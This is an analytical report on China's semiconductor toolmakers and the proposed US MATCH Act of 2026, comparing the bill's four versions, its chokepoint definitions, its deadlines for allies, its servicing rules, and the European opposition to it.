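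This weakness may be temporary. NAURA has taken control of Kingsemi, which makes tracks, and AMEC has bought a controlling stake in the toolmaker Sizone. Wang expects the industry to take three to five years to consolidate, after which the top three companies in each type of tool could have a clear lead. Until then, duplicate projects will take money and engineers that stronger companies could have used.

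*China's chip equipment makers ramp up expansion* (Chen, 2026) attributes Chinese toolmakers' recent growth to AI investment and new memory fabs as well as the replacement of imports. It also points to a worldwide shortage of tools, which pushes Chinese fabs towards domestic suppliers even when they could legally buy from abroad.

The controls probably sped up sales of Chinese etch and deposition tools, but they did not create the toolmakers or Beijing's determination to support them. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody can observe how much AMEC would have sold if Lam had kept all its customers. Lifting the controls now would probably not reverse the effect, since fabs would still have to plan for the controls to return.

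### Chinese tools at Samsung and SK Hynix

The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix also worry that Washington might restrict spare parts and maintenance for the American tools they already have. They have been testing AMEC's etchers for about two years for use in their Chinese fabs, according to Reuters' sources cited by the Thai business newspaper Bangkokbiznews (2026). They have not yet used the machines widely in production.

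AMEC's record at YMTC made the Korean companies more willing to try its machines. Price may also help, since Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights estimates that Chinese tools cost 20–30% less than comparable foreign ones. A large order from Samsung would be especially valuable to AMEC, because Samsung can compare AMEC's etchers directly with the best American and Japanese machines and has no patriotic reason to favor a Chinese supplier.

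Yet Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls*, reports that both companies are gradually replacing some Chinese tools with ones from South Korea, the United States and elsewhere. The two reports may concern different fabs. Chinese etchers could keep a plant in Xi'an or Wuxi running if American support stopped, while a plant in South Korea faces little risk of losing American tools unless it breaks American rules.

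Those rules could become stricter. The Select Committee and McGuire both want to bar fabs anywhere in the world from using both American and Chinese tools. Samsung would then have to choose between AMEC and the American suppliers it needs to run its most advanced fabs. Such a rule would deny Chinese toolmakers some of their most demanding potential customers. But it would also prevent Samsung from gradually switching its Chinese fabs to Chinese tools, which the company seems to be preparing to do in case American support ends.

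## The MATCH Act of 2026 and the dropped ban on cryogenic etch tools

In April 2026 members of the US Congress proposed the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, to bar immersion DUV scanners, cryogenic etchers and two other kinds of tool from all of China. Eighteen days later the main House sponsor removed the etchers from his bill but kept the scanners. The Act would also give Japan, the Netherlands and other allies a few months to match American restrictions. If they did not, the United States would impose the restrictions on their companies itself.

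### Four versions between April and June

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April, with ten co-sponsors from both parties. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator, introduced the Senate version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), on 13 April, and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, co-sponsored it. Baumgartner then rewrote his bill twice. The first rewrite, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), is dated 20 April. He wrote the second, the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 16 June, to attach the measure to the annual defence bill.

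| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 20 April | House amendment, 16 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV scanners | Named | Named | Covered by code | Covered by code |
| Cryogenic etchers | Named | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Through-silicon-via tools | Etch and deposition named | Etch and deposition named | Only etchers already under country-wide control | Only etchers already under country-wide control |
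| Cobalt deposition tools | Named | Named | Only those already under country-wide control | Only those already under country-wide control |
| Other tools under code 3B993 | Included unless officials exempt them | Included unless officials exempt them | Left to a review | Left to a review |
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
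| Servicing at advanced fabs | Licence required, always refused | Licence required, always refused | Licence required, no policy stated | Licence required, no policy stated |

The first House bill covered the four named kinds of tool "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". The substitute instead refers to entries on the US control list. For scanners, it uses the 3B993 entry for less precise immersion machines but removes the condition on alignment accuracy, so every immersion model is covered. This would close the gap that let Chinese fabs keep buying ASML's 1980Di.

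The substitute has no similar provision for etch. Some through-silicon-via and cobalt tools are still covered because they were already on the country-wide list, but that list does not include the deposition tools that line and fill the vias.

The change to 3B993 affected more than the cryogenic etchers, which received most of the attention. That code also covers conventional high-aspect-ratio etchers, deposition tools for hard masks and DRAM insulators, and many of the inspection tools that KLA sells. The early April version of the bill would have placed all of these tools under country-wide control by default. Since 20 April, the House text has guaranteed country-wide control only for the scanners.

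The ban on cryogenic etch tools was removed only from the House text. The Senate bill still included the ban when Senator Ricketts introduced the bill, so negotiators could restore it.

### Should Congress have treated the two tools alike?

Press reports gave two reasons for dropping the cryogenic ban: industry had objected, and existing rules already restricted sales to advanced fabs.

The better reason for dropping the country-wide ban is that it would have stopped few American sales that existing rules did not already restrict. In China, the companies most likely to want a cryogenic etcher for memory are YMTC, Samsung and SK Hynix. American companies already need a licence to supply YMTC, and the bill exempts existing foreign-owned fabs, such as Samsung's and SK Hynix's, from its country-wide controls. The ban's main benefit would have been to catch buyers who lied about where a machine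 was going.

Immersion scanners have many more legitimate buyers than cryogenic etch tools do. A fab can use the same scanner model to make 28 nm chips or, with multi-patterning, 7 nm ones. This makes a rule based on the customer's purpose easier to evade, as SMIC's orders for its older fabs showed. Under a country-wide ban, regulators don't have to work out what each fab intends to make, but the ban also hurts ordinary chipmaking.

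A ban on cryogenic etchers should do less collateral damage than a ban on immersion scanners, because few makers of ordinary chips need a cryogenic etcher. That is an argument for treating the etchers at least as strictly. Both tools have suppliers in two countries (the United States and Japan for cryogenic etchers, the Netherlands and Japan for immersion scanners), and China makes neither in large numbers.

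But the first bill was worded too broadly for this purpose. Sensor makers and research laboratories also etch silicon at very low temperatures, and a ban with no performance threshold would have covered their machines too. A limit on the depth and width of the etched hole, like those on the existing control list, could have solved the problem.

The strongest technical argument for treating the two tools differently is that Chinese fabs can work around the loss of cryogenic etchers more easily than the loss of immersion scanners. YMTC can add layers with conventional etchers by building the stack in decks. SMIC has no comparable way to make 7 nm chips without immersion scanners, which are already its substitute for EUV. A ban on scanners would also affect AI processors directly, while cryogenic etch mostly matters for flash memory.

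The industry's objections are harder to assess. Lam probably had much more to lose from restrictions on the other tools in 3B993 than from the cryogenic ban, because it can still sell many of those other tools to fabs making older chips. The substitute removed both threats, which suggests that the industry was concerned about more than cryogenic etchers.

Dropping the cryogenic ban may matter less than a rule in every version of the bill that would have the allies refuse to sell advanced Chinese fabs anything that American law can reach. Under that rule, Tokyo Electron could not sell YMTC a cryogenic etcher, or almost any other tool, even without a country-wide ban. If Congress weakened the rule, the missing ban would leave a much larger gap.

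### The bill's definition of a chokepoint

A tool counts as a chokepoint under the April House texts if Commerce and State Department officials find that no "country of concern" makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's product. The countries of concern include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but only China matters for this purpose, so a tool avoids the label only if China meets both the volume and the capability conditions.

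The U.S. Senate bill defines "high volume" and "comparable", which the House left undefined. Production is high volume if it is enough to meet 75% of current demand in the countries of concern. A Chinese tool is comparable if advanced chipmakers based elsewhere would choose it over the leading tool, or be indifferent between the two, after considering cost, speed, reliability and precision.

The table applies the 75% rule to earlier estimates of Chinese production. For scanners, it compares the five machines Aishengna planned to build in 2026 with the roughly 90 that Chinese buyers probably received from ASML in 2024.

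| Type of tool | Estimated share of Chinese demand met by Chinese companies | Increase needed to reach 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Etch and clean | 30% | 2.5 times |
| Deposition | 29% | 2.6 times |
| Metrology and inspection | 10% | 7.5 times |
| Immersion scanners | 6% | 13.5 times |

None of these classes comes close to 75%. Under the Senate definition, officials could therefore call nearly every advanced tool a chokepoint, including some that China already makes in useful quantities. China can meet the threshold for a particular tool even when the class average falls below it, so three examples are more informative.

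No public evidence shows that a Chinese company makes cryogenic etchers for memory in high volume, so the tool is a chokepoint under the House wording. The Senate bill compares tools that perform "the same function", which would let officials consider AMEC's conventional etchers for memory holes. But Samsung and SK Hynix have not used AMEC's etchers widely despite long trials, so they evidently don't consider them interchangeable with Lam's. The cryogenic etcher would therefore probably count as a chokepoint under both bills, even though the House removed it from the guaranteed list.

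Officials using the House wording could reasonably decide that a sputtering tool for through-silicon vias is not a chokepoint, because wide vias do not need the most precise machine and NAURA has a tenth of world sales of physical vapour deposition tools. But even if NAURA sold almost entirely in China, those sales would cover only roughly 30% of Chinese demand, which would not meet the Senate's volume requirement.

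Skyverse's bright-field inspection tool was still in trials in spring 2026, well short of high-volume production. Bright-field inspection tools meet both chambers' definitions of a chokepoint and are the clearest case of the three, but the later House texts would leave it to officials to add them after a review.

The definition is a poor measure of how much damage a ban would do, because it leaves out whether a fab could use a different method or rely on foreign machines it already owns. A Chinese tool can also be worse than the market leader's and still be good enough for YMTC. In that case, banning sales of the better tool would give a Chinese company more customers without stopping YMTC's production.

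Baumgartner's June amendment changed the comparison from the market leader's product to products sold by "the United States and allied supplier countries", which could make it easier for a tool to escape control. For example, officials might decide that a Chinese scanner as good as Nikon's was comparable, even if ASML's was better. Immersion scanners would stay controlled regardless, because they are on the guaranteed list.

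### Parts for review

The bill's definition of a chokepoint includes components as well as complete tools. The House substitute tells officials to consider six kinds of part:

- electrostatic chucks
- deep ultraviolet light sources
- certain radio-frequency power generators
- impedance matching networks
- optics
- lasers

The list is not exhaustive, and the bill would not automatically ban any of these parts, but it would push officials towards restricting them. If officials decide that a part is not a chokepoint, they would have to explain their method to Congress and certify that the US government has no information to the contrary.

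Chucks, generators and matching networks are important for etchers and plasma deposition tools, while light sources and optics are more important for scanners and inspection tools. Vacuum valves, one of China's weak points, are not on the list, but officials could add them.

Restricting parts would involve more governments. The bill treats any friendly country that makes a chokepoint tool or component as an "allied supplier country", so restricting optics could bring in Germany, and restricting generators could bring in Switzerland.

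Chinese toolmakers could also lose foreign parts because every version of the bill counts their factories among the facilities that allies must refuse to supply. A Japanese company would then be unable to sell NAURA a generator, even if generators were not on the chokepoint list. This is close to the broad ban on parts that McGuire recommended, and it could slow AMEC's progress in etching more than a ban on Lam's cryogenic machines would.

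### What happens if allies refuse

US officials would have to begin negotiating with the allies as soon as the bill became law. If the president signed it on 31 December 2026, the Senate's 150-day deadline would fall on 30 May 2027 and the House's 240-day deadline on 28 August. The longest extensions would move these deadlines to 28 August and 27 October respectively. An extension would require evidence that an ally was already taking concrete steps to adopt the controls.

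A longer deadline gives diplomats more time, but it also lets Chinese fabs keep buying for longer. At the 2024 rate of about 90 immersion scanners a year, they could buy another 74 in 300 days. Sales to China have since fallen as a share of ASML's revenue, so the actual number could be lower. The bill requires officials who want an extension to describe the steps they have taken against stockpiling.

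An ally that missed the deadline would face American controls on its companies' exports. The MATCH Act would allow controls on a foreign machine that contains any American content or a chip presumably made with American technology. The threshold for American content would no longer be the 25% that once kept ASML's EUV scanner outside US control. Officials could also restrict components already under US jurisdiction, for example by forbidding ASML to put a light source from its Californian supplier Cymer into a scanner bound for China.

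The later House texts add two more methods: ending the exemptions for tools shipped from partner countries and using General Prohibition 10. Washington could lift the controls once an ally adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its rules.

The Senate bill would require officials to certify separately for each country that diplomacy had failed and that waiting longer would seriously harm US security. It also calls for positive incentives to help reach an agreement. The House texts make the American controls more automatic, but they would expire after five years, while the Senate bill has no expiry date.

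### The servicing clauses

All four versions define servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and advice on adjusting a process, whether done in the fab or remotely. ASML could not avoid the rule by having engineers in the Netherlands diagnose a scanner in Shanghai.

The two bills as introduced would require officials to refuse every licence to service tools at a covered Chinese fab. The substitute still requires a licence but sets no standard for granting or refusing one. It does set a presumption of denial for sales, so the omission for servicing looks deliberate. A future administration could let ASML keep maintaining its scanners in China, either to protect the company's secrets or as a concession to the Dutch.

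The substitute's definition of country-wide controls also includes a licence requirement for servicing. This could extend the rule to immersion scanners at Chinese-owned fabs that make only older chips, where refusing a licence would do much more damage to ordinary production. Existing foreign-owned fabs, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, would be exempt, but a fab that Samsung built in China after the law took effect would not be.

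### Supporters and opponents

The sponsors want to close the gaps between American and allied rules. Ricketts argues that keeping advanced tools out of China is necessary to stop it from building its own chip industry, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. The texts also include the aim of a "level global playing field" for American companies.

The bill would address American toolmakers' complaint about unilateral controls by restricting Tokyo Electron and ASML at the same fabs. The later House texts add that nothing in them should lead officials to adopt controls that the allies' rules don't match in practice. But a long country-wide list would cost Lam, Applied Materials and KLA sales to fabs that make older chips. The June text suits the American companies better than the original bill did because it combines strict rules for allied companies with a short guaranteed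 list.

The Dutch government lobbied against the bill in June, arguing mainly that the Netherlands must decide its own export controls. Prime Minister Rob Jetten and the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, have promised to do everything in their power to stop it. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Sjoerdsma planned two days of talks in Washington from 9 December.

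ASML earns about a fifth of its revenue in China. JP Morgan estimates that the controls could reduce the company's 2028 revenue by 10%, or about half of what it would earn in China if that share held. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He offered closer coordination, but said that European controls already worked and that there was no leakage. Germany has its own commercial interest, since Zeiss and Trumpf are two of ASML's main suppliers. Zeiss warned that the measures would disproportionately burden European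 companies.

Šefčovič and the bill's sponsors seem to mean different things by "leakage". ASML's sales to Chinese companies that the US restricts could be legal under Dutch law. Brussels sees such legal sales as the European system working, while the sponsors see them as a gap that the bill should close.

Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon also have a lot to lose, but no Japanese official appears in the reports of the protests that week. Japan's position matters more for etch than the Netherlands' position, because Tokyo Electron is Lam's main rival. If Japan quietly accepted the rules while the Netherlands resisted, the United States could secure controls on most etchers before it settled the dispute over scanners.

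The White House has kept some distance from the bill. 葉 reports that, according to a senior European official, the White House described it to the EU as Congress's own initiative. Beijing condemned the plan to add export controls to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### The defence bill and a possible delay to 2027

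Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might not pass alone. By mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators then had to agree on a final text.

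On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the three export-control bills needed. The most prominent of the three concerns sales of Nvidia's AI processors. Senator Jim Banks then said that export-control legislation from Ricketts, presumably the MATCH Act, was also "baked into" the defence bill (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026).

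Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said the MATCH Act was too broad and needed changes before Congress could approve it, IO+ reported on 8 December. If lawmakers could not agree on the changes in time, they might leave the act out of the defence bill and return to it in 2027. Gallego still expected enough support in Congress for further restrictions on China.

The MATCH Act will expire if it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, and could reconsider which etch, deposition and inspection tools to include.
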